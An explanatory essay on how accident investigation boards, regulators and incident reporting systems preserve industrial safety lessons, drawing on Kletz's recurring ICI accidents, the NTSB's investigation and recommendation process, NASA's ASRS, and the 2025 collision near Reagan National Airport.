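# Accident investigation boards and regulators as keepers of an industry's lessons

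## What does it mean to keep an industry's lessons outside the firm?

In industrial safety, external memory means the records, rules and staff outside a firm that keep the lessons of its failures and bring them back into use. The airlines' external memory includes the public board that investigates plane crashes, the regulator that turns the board's findings into rules, and the office that collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes. Companies also investigate their accidents, and they usually know their own equipment better than an outsider does, but they forget what they learn, which is the argument for keeping the lessons outside the firm as well.

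Trevor Kletz gave that argument its best-known form in *Lessons from Disaster* (1993). He had worked for 38 years at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British chemical company, and had become its first technical safety adviser. He argued that accidents recur even after someone has worked out how to prevent them, because the people who learned the lesson retire or change jobs and the company forgets it. New Scientist's *Safety and the short-term memory* (1993), a review of the book, mentions four serious accidents in the British chemical industry that happened again in the same company ten or more years later.

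Kletz (1976), in *Some Accidents Which Have Recurred After Ten or More Years*, a newsletter for ICI staff, had already described several such pairs. In 1928 workers at the company's Billingham factory were modifying a gas main three feet across. Nobody knew that the closed valve between them and a gas-holder was leaking. One of the men struck a match to see what he was doing, and the explosion killed a man. The investigators concluded that nobody should ever trust a valve alone. Workers should also insert a slip-plate, a solid plate that blocks the pipe, which the report described as easy to fit and absolutely reliable.

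In 1967 an ICI fitter took the cover off a large pump that needed repair. The suction valve was open, and hot oil came out and caught fire. Nobody had fitted slip-plates because it was not the custom. The practice had lapsed at some point in the 39 years since an earlier explosion, and Kletz could not establish when or why. He thought that perhaps the men who remembered the explosion had left and their successors saw only extra work.

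ICI still had the 1928 report, which Kletz came across in the files long after everybody had forgotten it. This complicates the idea that companies have no memory at all. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a set of guidelines from a European association of safety specialists, disagrees with Kletz on roughly this ground, arguing that organisations can build knowledge into equipment, design rules, procedures and databases, where it does not depend on anyone remembering it. That seems right, but recorded knowledge still has to be used, and ICI had the fire despite having the report on file.

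### The places where a firm holds what it knows

The management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson gave the standard account of where organisations keep their memory in "Organizational Memory" (1991). *A Literature Review on Organizational Memory from 1991 to 2021* (Florescu and Ispas, 2022) gives their definition of organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's history "that can be brought to bear on present decisions". A report that nobody can find, or that nobody thinks to look for, is stored information but hardly meets the second half of that definition.

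Walsh and Ungson named five stores inside the firm, and the slip-plate example illustrates all of them. Individuals hold memories, like the men who had seen the 1928 explosion. Culture holds stories and shared beliefs, including the belief that a careful fitter never trusts a valve. Transformations are work procedures, such as a written instruction to isolate a pump before opening it. Structures are the roles people occupy, such as the supervisor who must sign the work permit. Ecology is the physical workplace, where the ICI engineers who discussed the case with Kletz in 1976 suspected a failure. They thought slip-plating may have died out because designers built plants with nowhere to insert a slip-plate.

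Walsh and Ungson called the stores of knowledge outside a firm external archives. Florescu and Ispas list competitors, partners, former employees and consultancy firms, and they doubt that most of these are much use. A competitor has little reason to help, and a company can hardly recover what a dismissed employee knew. They count an outside store as part of a firm's memory only if the firm can get at it when it needs to. A public body meets this test more easily than a rival, since it has no commercial reason to withhold its findings and normally publishes them.

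Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, point out that Walsh and Ungson cite no empirical studies and that their map leaves out a firm's own paper files and databases. They assume this was an oversight, but it is a large one here, given where the 1928 report was. They instead watched staff at a company telephone hotline. To begin answering one routine call, an agent used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper, and most of the mental work was knowing which of them to consult. Foroughi, Coraiola and colleagues, in *Organizational Memory Studies*, describe a broader shift from seeing memory as a storage bin, with many researchers now treating remembering as something groups of people keep doing and often argue about. Both criticisms suggest that even a good archive of accident lessons is of little help unless somebody has a reason to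 open it.

### Recording, retaining, retrieving, acting

Remembering accidents, whether inside a firm or outside it, involves four tasks. Someone has to record what happened and why, and someone has to keep that record after the people involved have gone. Someone has to find it when a similar decision comes up, perhaps decades later and in a plant that looks quite different. And someone with authority over the equipment or the procedure has to act on it.

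Safety researchers divide the process in slightly different ways. ESReDA lists reporting, analysis, planning a correction, carrying it out and checking that it worked. Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, says lessons are lost in dissemination, implementation, storage and retrieval. Both include putting the lesson into practice, and people who have done the work agree that this matters. In Human Factors 101's *Remembering Trevor Kletz* (2020), a former British safety official reports that many companies confuse telling people about a lesson with learning it. Newsletters and briefings spread the details, but the lesson lasts only if something changes, ideally the equipment itself.

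The four tasks are worth separating because firms fail at different ones. In 1965 an ICI operator opened the door of a filter that was still under pressure, and the door crushed him. The company did not fully recognise at the time that the design made such a mistake almost inevitable, so it changed less than it should have. Nine years later a driver opened the hatch of a pressurised road tanker and died in much the same way. The failure was in recording, since the full lesson was never written down. In 1969 an ethylene compressor house exploded and killed four men, and ICI publicised the accident widely. Two years later a hydrogen compressor house blew up because people failed to retrieve the lesson. They had the record, but they believed that hydrogen behaved differently from ethylene and did not see that the lesson applied to them.

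People can fail to act even when everyone knows the facts. New Scientist gives the example of the London Underground, where escalators caught fire about 20 times a year between 1958 and 1987. Staff called these fires "smoulderings", and managers did not carry out the recommendations from earlier fires. In 1987 a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people.

Outside bodies can fail in the same ways. Since 1982 European law has required operators of hazardous plants to report major accidents to the authorities, who store the findings in a shared database, now called eMARS. France, Germany and Japan built databases of their own. Wood, Koutelos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, observe that several such databases are free for anyone to consult, yet well-known lessons still go unused. ESReDA calls such an unused collection a "cemetery for reports". One of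 the paper's cases is the West Fertilizer depot in Texas, where ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire in April 2013 and killed 15 people. Public reports on earlier accidents had already covered the danger of contaminated ammonium nitrate and the need for fire detection where it is stored, but nobody applied those lessons at the depot.

One remedy is to show people accident records without relying on them to search. In *Learning Lessons from Accidents*, Mellin and Bond concede that nothing guarantees that a decision-maker will consult an accident database. They compare this to writers who don't open a dictionary because they don't know they have misspelt a word, which a word processor would underline for them. They suggest that design software could do the same. An engineer who specified a distillation column for ethylene oxide would see a red line under the words, linked to the record of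 nine earlier explosions in such columns. This would make the record easier to find, but the engineer could still ignore it.

Broekema makes a more general argument that the risk of forgetting should be lowest when the same unit learns, stores and applies a lesson, and should rise with every handover. He expects the risk to be highest when an external body such as a crisis inquiry does the learning, because the lesson must first get into the organisation and then reach the people who need it. He predicts this from theory and offers no data. Still, it is the most direct challenge to the idea of external memory, since it implies that outsiders start at a disadvantage in the two tasks that the archives already do badly.

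### Three kinds of outside body

How large that handicap is depends partly on legal powers, and these differ a good deal from one kind of body to another.

An investigation board finds the causes of accidents and recommends changes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this for aviation and other transport, and Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in 1990 to do it for chemical plants. A board can examine wreckage, question witnesses, demand documents and publish its conclusions. It then issues safety recommendations, which are numbered, published requests for a named company, regulator or other body to make a specific change. It cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or write safety rules for the industry, and recipients may decline its recommendations. These limits are deliberate, because witnesses have less to fear from an investigator who cannot punish them,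 and a board that doesn't write the safety rules has less reason to defend them when an accident shows they were inadequate.

An incident reporting system gathers errors and near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the US since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send in reports, and NASA removes the names before anyone else sees them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has agreed not to use the reports to punish people, except where they concern accidents or crimes. NASA can analyse the reports and send out alerts, but it cannot compel anyone to report or order a change. ESReDA warns that such voluntary systems often miss a large share of events, because people fear reprisals or doubt that anyone will read their reports.

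A regulator can make a lesson binding. The FAA can write rules, inspect airlines and manufacturers, impose fines and ground a type of aircraft. Its airworthiness directives are legally binding orders to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. But it normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments before a rule takes effect, and it has to weigh the costs of major rules against their benefits. People also tell the FAA less because it can take away their licences.

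Private bodies can also keep an industry's lessons. The Institution of Chemical Engineers, a British professional society, publishes the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, which Kletz helped to found. In *Stories to keep us safe*, Macleod (2020) calls it the profession's "memory book", Kletz's term for a collection of accident reports that people would go back to. It reaches engineers at many companies, but only those who choose to read it.

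None of these bodies does all four tasks well. Boards are best at recording accidents, while reporting systems are best at recording the near misses that a board would never hear of. Only the regulator can force anyone to act. A lesson therefore often has to pass between public bodies before it reaches a firm, which adds to the handovers that worry Broekema.

### What would count as better than companies

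An outside body could keep lessons longer than companies do, share them with more firms, and prevent more repeats of the same accident. The ICI cases provide a rough baseline for comparison.

The company's lessons lasted anywhere from a couple of years to a few decades. People also drop rules when they no longer know their purpose. After a propylene fire in 1956, ICI put equipment handling liquefied flammable gases in open-sided buildings, where leaks could disperse. In 1968 its designers, who had forgotten the reason for the open walls, enclosed a new compressor house almost completely to spare a neighbouring workshop the noise. The company pulled the new walls down after the ethylene explosion of 1969. The engineers who reviewed these cases proposed adding a note to every standard to explain why it existed, and an outside body that keeps the reasons along with the rules would have an advantage.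 Keeping every lesson forever would not be ideal, though. Broekema notes that lessons go out of date, and that too many of them make the right one harder to find in a hurry.

Outsiders ought to do best at gathering lessons from many sites and passing them on to others. In 1948 a blocked line on an ICI pilot plant cleared suddenly, and a pipe swung round and killed a chargehand. Twenty years later a blocked vent on a storage tank led to a burst that killed two men. The two sites were 200 yards apart, under different managers, and nobody involved in the later accident had heard of the earlier one. A national body can also learn from every company's disasters, whereas a single company has few of its own. But a lesson loses some of its context on the way, as ESReDA points out, so the firm that receives it has to work out how it applies to different equipment.

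A drop in repeat accidents is the most important measure, but also the hardest to interpret. Serious accidents are rare, so ten years without one may be due as much to luck as to remembered lessons, and equipment improves for reasons unrelated to past disasters. A fair test would compare how often the same causes recur at firms covered by an outside body and at similar firms that rely on their own files. It would also have to count the repeat accidents that happened while the lesson was in a public archive, as it was before the explosion in Texas.

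## How does an investigation board turn an accident into a lasting record?

Federal officials have investigated American air crashes since 1926, and the NTSB has done the job since 1967. It also covers railways, roads, shipping, pipelines and commercial spaceflight. The agency had 416 employees in September 2025 and takes on more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Its staff follow roughly the same steps each time, which the NTSB sets out in *The Investigative Process*. They decide whether to launch an investigation, gather facts, analyse them and publish a report, ideally within one to two years. Then they press people to act on the recommendations.

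A case in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* went through all of these steps. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as the plane climbed after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries.

### Collecting the evidence

After a major accident, the NTSB sends a "Go Team" led by an investigator-in-charge. Each of the other investigators runs a group that covers one subject, such as the engines, the weather, air traffic control or the crew's health and workload. They set up a command post, usually in a hotel, and meet every evening to compare progress. The flight recorders go to a laboratory in Washington, where engineers can recover data from badly damaged devices.

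A cockpit recorder can yield more than the crew's words. In *An Accident of History*, an essay on crash reports as historical writing, the historian Peter Galison follows the inquiry into Air Florida Flight 90, which took off from Washington in heavy snow in January 1982 and hit a bridge. The pilots had set the engines by a gauge that showed normal take-off thrust. Investigators analysed the background noise on the cockpit tape, worked out how fast the compressors were turning, and found that the engines had been well short of full take-off power. Boeing engineers then taped over a pressure probe on a similar aircraft to imitate ice. The gauge read 2.04, the correct setting for take-off, when the true figure was 1.70. Simulator flights with that much thrust and icy wings ended in the same crash.

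Investigators depend on other people to preserve evidence until they can get to it. The voice recorder on the Alaska Airlines flight kept only the most recent two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power in time, so it recorded over the sound of the accident.

### Letting the manufacturer in

Boeing took part in the Air Florida tests because the NTSB relies on a "party system". An agency of about 400 people can't employ experts on every engine and control system, so it borrows them. The NTSB's *The Party System* gives the rules. The FAA is by law a party to every aviation investigation, and the NTSB chooses the rest, generally the airline, the unions and the companies that made the aircraft and its engines. Their specialists join the working groups and report to the NTSB's investigators. Parties may not send lawyers or anyone else who works on litigation. A large investigation can involve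 more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

The obvious objection is that companies with a lot of money at stake are helping to investigate themselves. Galison's account of a second crash gives some idea of how they behave. In July 1989 a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crew used the throttles to steer to Sioux City, Iowa, but 112 of the 296 people on board died. General Electric, which made the engine, blamed United's inspectors and the titanium supplier. United said its inspectors could not have seen the crack in the disk, because earlier treatment of the metal might have squeezed it shut. The pilots' union blamed the FAA's design standards.

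Victims have no comparable role. The federal court opinion *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (Conlon, 1991) cites a case in which a lower court ordered the NTSB to let a dead person's representative observe its investigation of a manufacturer, but an appeals court reversed the order.

The NTSB says that the parties to an investigation help establish the facts but do not interpret them. They check the factual reports for accuracy, then take no part in the analysis. They may propose findings and recommendations, but only in documents that the NTSB publishes, and they cannot speak to the Board's members at the meeting where the members decide the case. The parties also have reason to watch each other, since a fact that hurts the airline may help the engine maker.

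The results suggest that these rules do some good. The Board rejected United's defence that the crack had been shut during inspection, because chemists had found inspection dye inside it. In the Alaska Airlines case, the Board blamed Boeing and criticised the FAA. But these cases are better evidence that the Board draws its own conclusions than that it can get all the evidence it needs. A manufacturer's engineers know which records exist and which tests might embarrass the company, and an outside investigator may not know what to ask for. Rivalry between the parties doesn't help much either if they would all prefer to avoid the same subject. Galison thinks they often would, because a narrow cause limits everyone's liability and leaves the rest of the industry unchanged.

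### The docket and the vote

The factual reports go into a public file called the docket, along with laboratory studies, interviews and the parties' submissions. Sometimes the Board also holds a hearing, where witnesses testify under oath, and adds the transcript to the docket. Its hearing on the collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter near Washington in January 2025 lasted 33 hours over three days.

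A docket can run to thousands of pages. It is probably the most underrated record in the system, because it preserves the arguments the Board rejected. Galison used dockets to reconstruct disputes the Board had settled years earlier, including the pilots' case against the FAA after Flight 232.

NTSB staff then draft a report containing an analysis and a statement of "probable cause". The Board has up to five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. In the most important cases they debate the draft and vote on it in public, but most accidents get much less attention. In 2025 the members adopted 18 reports themselves, while officials approved another 1,418 on their behalf.

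The Alaska Airlines report, published in June 2025, found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Workers had opened the panel in the factory without making the required record, so nothing prompted anyone to check that the bolts had gone back in. The Board concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and listed the FAA's weak enforcement as a contributing factor.

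It also issued 19 new safety recommendations. Each recommendation has a permanent number. In A-89-56, for instance, "A" stands for aviation and "89" for 1989. The Board wrote A-89-56 after part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines plane in flight in 1988. It asked the FAA to require formal training for inspectors who look for hidden cracks.

### What keeps a recommendation alive

The 1928 ICI report sat in a file because nobody had a duty to do anything more with it, whereas an NTSB recommendation creates work for other people until the Board closes it.

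Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in writing within 90 days. The reply must say whether the Secretary accepts all, part or none of the recommendation, with a timetable for anything accepted and reasons for anything refused. The NTSB must publish both the recommendation and the reply. The Secretary also sends Congress a yearly report on unfinished and rejected recommendations about airline operations. The law does not require manufacturers, airlines or state governments to reply, but the NTSB asks them in *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* to do so within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

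NTSB staff assess each reply and propose a recommendation status, which is the Board's public label for how things stand. The members approve it. These are the main labels:

| Recommendation status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open—Await Response | The recipient has not yet sent a reply that the Board can assess. |
| Open—Acceptable Response | The recipient's plan would satisfy the Board, but the work is unfinished. |
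| Open—Unacceptable Response | The Board thinks the reply falls short and is still asking for more. |
| Closed—Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the Board asked. |
| Closed—Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient met the same aim in another way. |
| Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient did more than the Board asked. |
| Closed—Unacceptable Action | The recipient did not do enough, and the Board has stopped asking. |

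A closed recommendation therefore does not always mean that the problem was fixed, although the Board closes far more recommendations as acceptable than as unacceptable. On September 30, 2025, it had 1,143 open recommendations.

If investigators find the same hazard in a later accident, the Board can reiterate its earlier recommendation in the new report. In the Alaska Airlines case, it reiterated five recommendations addressed to the FAA and three airline associations. Reiteration imposes no direct penalty on the recipient, but it puts on record that the Board had asked for the change before the later accident.

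The NTSB also reminds its own investigators of past lessons. When a Board member travels to an accident, staff prepare a one- or two-page "rapid report" on similar accidents, earlier investigations and relevant recommendations. They wrote 11 in 2025. Companies could easily copy this practice, which doesn't rely on anyone thinking to search. Outsiders have to search for themselves in CAROL (Case Analysis and Reporting Online), a free public database of investigations and recommendations.

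For more than 30 years the Board also published a Most Wanted List of the safety improvements it considered most urgent. The NTSB (2023) retired the list at the end of 2023, and its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the agency could campaign more nimbly without a formal list. No new list has replaced it, but a "Safety Issues" section on the NTSB website highlights recommendations that still need action. Staff also campaign through social media, email and meetings.

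The change may have been a bigger loss than the announcement suggested. A fixed list gave officials something definite to answer, and in 2016 the Department of Transportation responded to it issue by issue. In May 2024 Congress also repealed a requirement for the Secretary to send it yearly reports on the regulatory status of recommendations. The 90-day replies continue, but the department now has fewer regular occasions to explain why it has not carried out an old recommendation.

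### Independence from the department and the courts

Congress placed the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation, then moved it out with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 on the grounds that an investigator should be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The department regulates transport and runs parts of it, including air traffic control, so its own decisions may have helped cause an accident.

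After the 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, for example, the NTSB found within six weeks that a helicopter route passed too close to the path of aircraft using one of the airport's runways, and it sent the FAA two urgent recommendations. The FAA belongs to the Department of Transportation, so under the old arrangement the investigators would have been criticising another part of their own department. The separation is incomplete, since the president still chooses the board's members and Congress still sets its budget.

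Congress has also barred the use of any part of the Board's reports in civil suits for damages over the accident. After Flight 232, the plaintiffs' lawyers wanted to show the jury the Board's report, and General Electric objected. A court in Colorado had recently admitted most of another report, leaving out only the probable cause. Judge Conlon refused to do the same. She said the probable cause took up one paragraph of a 123-page report, so admitting the rest would put the Board's work at the centre of the trial.

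She said the ban exists because juries should reach their own conclusions and because Congress wanted to keep the Board "free of the entanglement of such suits". The ban also helps the record. If a sentence in a report could decide who paid a billion dollars, the parties would fight over every sentence and have more reason to hold back what they knew.

The ban protects the Board's reasoning more than its witnesses, though. Investigators can still give sworn depositions about the facts they found, and anyone can read the docket. A mechanic who talks to the NTSB does not get a full "safe space", which is legal protection against others disclosing what people tell safety investigators or using it against them.

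### What a single probable cause leaves out

Galison's main argument is that crash investigators find many connected conditions, any of which might have prevented the accident had it been different, but must then name a probable cause, and they tend to settle on one person, part or moment. In the Air Florida case, they found that a de-icing truck had the wrong nozzle, so its spray contained 18% glycol instead of 30%. They also looked at gate delays and the aircraft's design, but the Board put most of the blame on the captain.

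After Flight 232, the Board focused on the inspector who had missed a crack almost half an inch long, 760 flights before the disk failed. Its report also described other ways people might have prevented the crash. The aircraft's designers could have moved the hydraulic lines further apart or fitted valves to stop all the fluid from escaping. General Electric had switched to a cleaner way of melting titanium just after the supplier made this batch. The FAA had treated the loss of all three hydraulic systems as a one-in-a-billion event, which made sense only if nothing outside those systems could damage them all at once. One Board member, Jim Burnett, dissented and held the FAA, General Electric and the aircraft's manufacturer equally responsible.

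Someone who remembered only the probable cause of Flight 232 would learn to supervise inspectors more closely, but would miss the more useful lesson that a single failure can disable three supposedly independent backups. That lesson applies to many machines that have no fan disk. ICI's engineers made a similar mistake when they assumed that a lesson about ethylene did not apply to hydrogen.

Galison has no doubt that the changes these reports led to have saved lives. A narrow cause has the advantage that somebody can fix it. The Board's recommendations also go beyond the probable cause. The Alaska Airlines investigators raised problems with oxygen training for crews, infants sitting on adults' laps and the lost cockpit recording, none of which involved the missing bolts. Much of what the probable cause leaves out is still in the record, beyond the summary.

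In 1994 the international rules for air accident reports began to call for "deeper systemic causes" as well as immediate ones. Australia dropped the section on cause altogether, and some French reports replaced it with separate sections on how the accident happened and the conditions around it. The NTSB still names a probable cause, sometimes focusing on management and sometimes on an individual worker. In the Alaska Airlines case it blamed Boeing's management instead of the factory workers. Six weeks later it attributed the death of a railway worker in Massachusetts mainly to a machine operator who had not checked that the track was clear, and listed the employers' poor communication as a contributing factor.

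A different heading would not end the disagreement. When an ATR-72 airliner crashed in icy weather at Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, the NTSB mainly blamed the plane's French manufacturer and the French regulator. French investigators mainly blamed the American crew for flying too long in freezing drizzle.

### The Chemical Safety Board's version

Congress copied much of the NTSB's design when it created the CSB in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, although the CSB did not begin work until 1998. Like the NTSB, it has presidentially appointed members, labels its recommendations open or closed, and cannot issue fines. The law bars the use of its conclusions in damages suits and gives the Environmental Protection Agency and the Secretary of Labor 180 days to answer its recommendations, twice as long as the Secretary of Transportation has to answer the NTSB's. The CSB is much smaller, with a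 few dozen staff, so it can investigate only a small share of serious chemical accidents in depth.

The board's investigators usually look for root causes, meaning the failures of management and design behind the immediate mistake. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, they examined the operators' errors but also traced the accident to cost-cutting and poor oversight at the top of the company. This partly answers Galison's complaint. It also makes follow-up harder, because an official can check whether a company has fitted a valve much more easily than whether its executives have started to take safety seriously.

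## What do incident reporting systems keep that companies lose?

An investigation board usually starts work after a serious accident. Often someone else had already made the same mistake without causing harm, but the board learns of this only after the accident.

On December 1, 1974, strong crosswinds at Washington National Airport forced TWA Flight 514 to divert to Dulles, in Virginia. In snow and poor visibility, a controller told the crew that they were cleared for the approach. Pilots commonly took those words as permission to descend to the altitude where the final approach began, in this case 1,800 feet. Controllers meant only that the crew should now do its own navigating. Neither group realised that the other understood the phrase differently. The Boeing 727 descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

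NTSB investigators found that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that there was no system for passing such a warning to the pilots of other airlines.

United had done much of what Kletz wanted companies to do. Within weeks, it heard about the near miss, recorded it and told the people who might repeat it. A better memory at United would not have saved anyone on the TWA flight. Near misses are also harder to learn from than crashes, because they leave no wreckage and attract no public inquiry. Often the only evidence is the account of the person who made the mistake, and in 1974 pilots had good reason to keep quiet about their mistakes.

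### How NASA handles a report

Pilots were unlikely to confess their mistakes to the FAA, so its administrator turned to NASA, which had no power to punish anyone and employed researchers who studied human error. The FAA agreed to pay for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA opened it on April 15, 1976.

The FAA offers limited immunity to pilots who send NASA a report within ten days. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension. The immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or mistakes that show somebody is not competent to fly. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

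A pilot who claims immunity has to prove that the report was sent on time, but NASA is not supposed to keep a record of who sent it. NASA staff therefore stamp the date on an identification strip from the form and return it to the pilot, who then holds the only proof. Reports of accidents or crimes go to the authorities with the names still on them.

The FAA probably gives up little in this bargain, because it would never have heard about most of these mistakes otherwise.

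NASA's analysts include specialists in every branch of aviation. When they remove the names from a report, they keep the details that explain what happened. If a report points to a hazard, NASA sends an alert to the organisation with the authority to fix it. It sent 36 alerts in February 2026, including 13 about airports and eight about air traffic control equipment or procedures. It has sent more than 8,150 since 1976.

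NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026 it received slightly fewer than usual, 8,846. Airline and air taxi pilots sent just over half of that month's reports, and mechanics sent 260.

Those figures come to roughly one alert for every 280 reports, so most reports have to be useful in some other way. NASA puts a selection into a public database, which people have searched about 420,000 times since 2006, or fewer than 60 times a day. Its monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, gets more than 1.5 million reads a year. Each issue prints extracts from reports on a theme, in the words of the people who made the mistakes. The comparison is rough, since one search may matter more than many casual reads, but it supports Mellin and Bond's point that people rarely look for a lesson they don't know they need. A pilot who would never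 search for "misunderstood approach clearance" might still read about one in the newsletter.

Some lessons have become rules or standard training. NASA says that ASRS contributed heavily to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation and tasks during the busiest parts of a flight. It also claims a part in the early development of crew resource management, which teaches pilots to share work and speak up about errors. More recently, airlines replaced the term "pilot not flying" with "pilot monitoring", which makes it clearer that the second pilot has a job to do. These are NASA's own accounts, and other people worked on all of these changes. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

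### What voluntary reports cannot count

NASA warns users of its data not to treat the 2.3 million ASRS reports as a measure of how often things go wrong. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, but it does not know whether that is more than half of all such events or a small fraction. Near misses in the air may also seem more common in one area than another only because more of the local pilots have heard of ASRS.

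Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Many American operators run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which gives employees some protection from punishment when they report safety problems to their own company. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) collects such reports from smaller operators. According to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), ACSF's 292 participating members filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, and the number involving a violation fell from six to zero.

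The foundation says the decline in reports might mean that flying had become safer, that the winter weather and holiday traffic had ended, or that employees had become less willing to report. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, suggested that the last explanation could be the most likely, because reports to NASA had stayed high. A manager who took the decline as good news could be making a serious mistake that the reports alone would not reveal.

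Flight data can fill some of the gap. Airlines routinely download data from ordinary flights and look for events such as unstable approaches or unusually steep descents. The equipment records these whether or not the pilots noticed them or were willing to report them. The FAA and the industry pool the airlines' flight data and employee reports with government data in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). Its analysts can look for a hazard across many companies, which nobody could do for TWA in 1974.

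Flight data and pilots' reports work best together. Flight data can show that 40 crews descended too early on the same approach, and a pilot's report can explain that they all misunderstood the same phrase, but only if someone asks about that approach.

### The collision near Reagan National

At 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet operated by PSA Airlines was about to land at Reagan Washington National Airport. An Army Black Hawk on a training flight was following a helicopter corridor along the Potomac River. The two aircraft collided about half a mile from the airport, killing all 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter. It was the deadliest airline crash on American soil in over two decades, Skores reported for CNN.

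The corridor, Route 4, ran beneath the approach path to Runway 33. Helicopters there were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet, and the Black Hawk was at about 300, as FlightGlobal reported. Even a helicopter at the right height would have passed uncomfortably close to an airliner on the approach. Controllers dealt with this largely through visual separation, in which one pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and agrees to keep clear of it. The method is quick and lets a busy airport handle more flights, but at night it relies on a pilot spotting the right set of lights over a city.

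Six weeks after the collision, the NTSB reported 15,214 "close proximity events" at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, in which a helicopter and a commercial aircraft came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these events, they came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically, Daleo reported in *Flying*.

The 15,214 events come to about 13 a day, with roughly two a month in the closer group. Two aircraft can meet the definition while most of a mile apart and in plain view of each other, so some news coverage went too far in calling all the events near misses. The total is also less certain than it looks. The NTSB investigator Jana Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the Board that the first estimates came from ASIAS and that later ones conflicted with them.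 The NTSB set up a separate group to determine what data had existed, who could see it and how they had used it before the accident.

Even so, the disagreement was over how large the number was, and existing data already showed that helicopters and airliners kept coming close to each other over the same stretch of river. "There clearly were indicators," NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said when the first count came out.

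The Board finished its investigation in January 2026, after publishing more than 19,000 pages of evidence, and approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations. Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* quotes much of the probable cause, which begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach. It then lists the FAA's failure to regularly review its routes and "available data" or to act on recommendations about the risk of a collision, and the system's excessive reliance on visual separation. The Board also blamed an overloaded control tower and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about errors in their instruments, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

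This is a much more awkward case for external memory than TWA 514. In 1974 one airline had the warning, and the obvious remedy was to share it. By 2025 the industry had spent decades building ways to share warnings, and the FAA had access to the relevant data and the power to move the route. Broekema would expect a low risk of forgetting when the same organisation holds a lesson and can apply it. But the FAA is very large, and Homendy told senators that information had failed to flow between its own offices as well as between the FAA and the Pentagon.

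A second explanation is that frequent close encounters stop looking like warnings. Controllers and pilots had handled thousands of them without a collision, which might have seemed like evidence that the arrangement worked. The criticism also relies partly on hindsight. Analysts who watch national data see many worrying patterns, most of which never lead to a crash, and a total of 15,214 is hard to interpret without comparable figures for other airports. The 85 closest encounters are harder to excuse, as are the warnings from people who knew the airspace. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* says the FAA had received such warnings repeatedly.

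### A receiver in the cockpit

The most disputed recommendation concerned Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast, or ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, height and speed about once a second. The FAA has required this in most controlled airspace since January 2020. ADS-B In, which the FAA does not require, receives these broadcasts, shows pilots the traffic around them and can sound an alert.

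Airliners already carry an older collision-warning system, but near the ground it stops telling pilots to climb or descend. In an NTSB simulation of an ADS-B system with alerts, the American Airlines crew would have heard a first warning, with the helicopter's direction and distance, 59 seconds before the collision and a second 35 seconds before it (NTSB news release, 2026).

Homendy told the Senate that the accident would not have happened if the jet had carried ADS-B In. *Flying*'s more cautious account of the findings says the crews would have had more time to react if the jet had carried ADS-B In and the helicopter's ADS-B Out had been working. The helicopter's ADS-B Out was not working. This supports requiring both ADS-B In and ADS-B Out, since a receiver is much less useful when other aircraft do not broadcast.

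The helicopter was not broadcasting its position because its equipment had failed, and the Army had in any case authorised the crew to fly without broadcasting. Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) traces the permission to a 2018 agreement between the FAA and the Pentagon, which Congress then wrote into law. The military worries that anyone with a tracking app can follow its aircraft, because ADS-B signals are largely unencrypted. That concern is reasonable for a secret mission, but this was a training flight beside one of the country's busiest airports.

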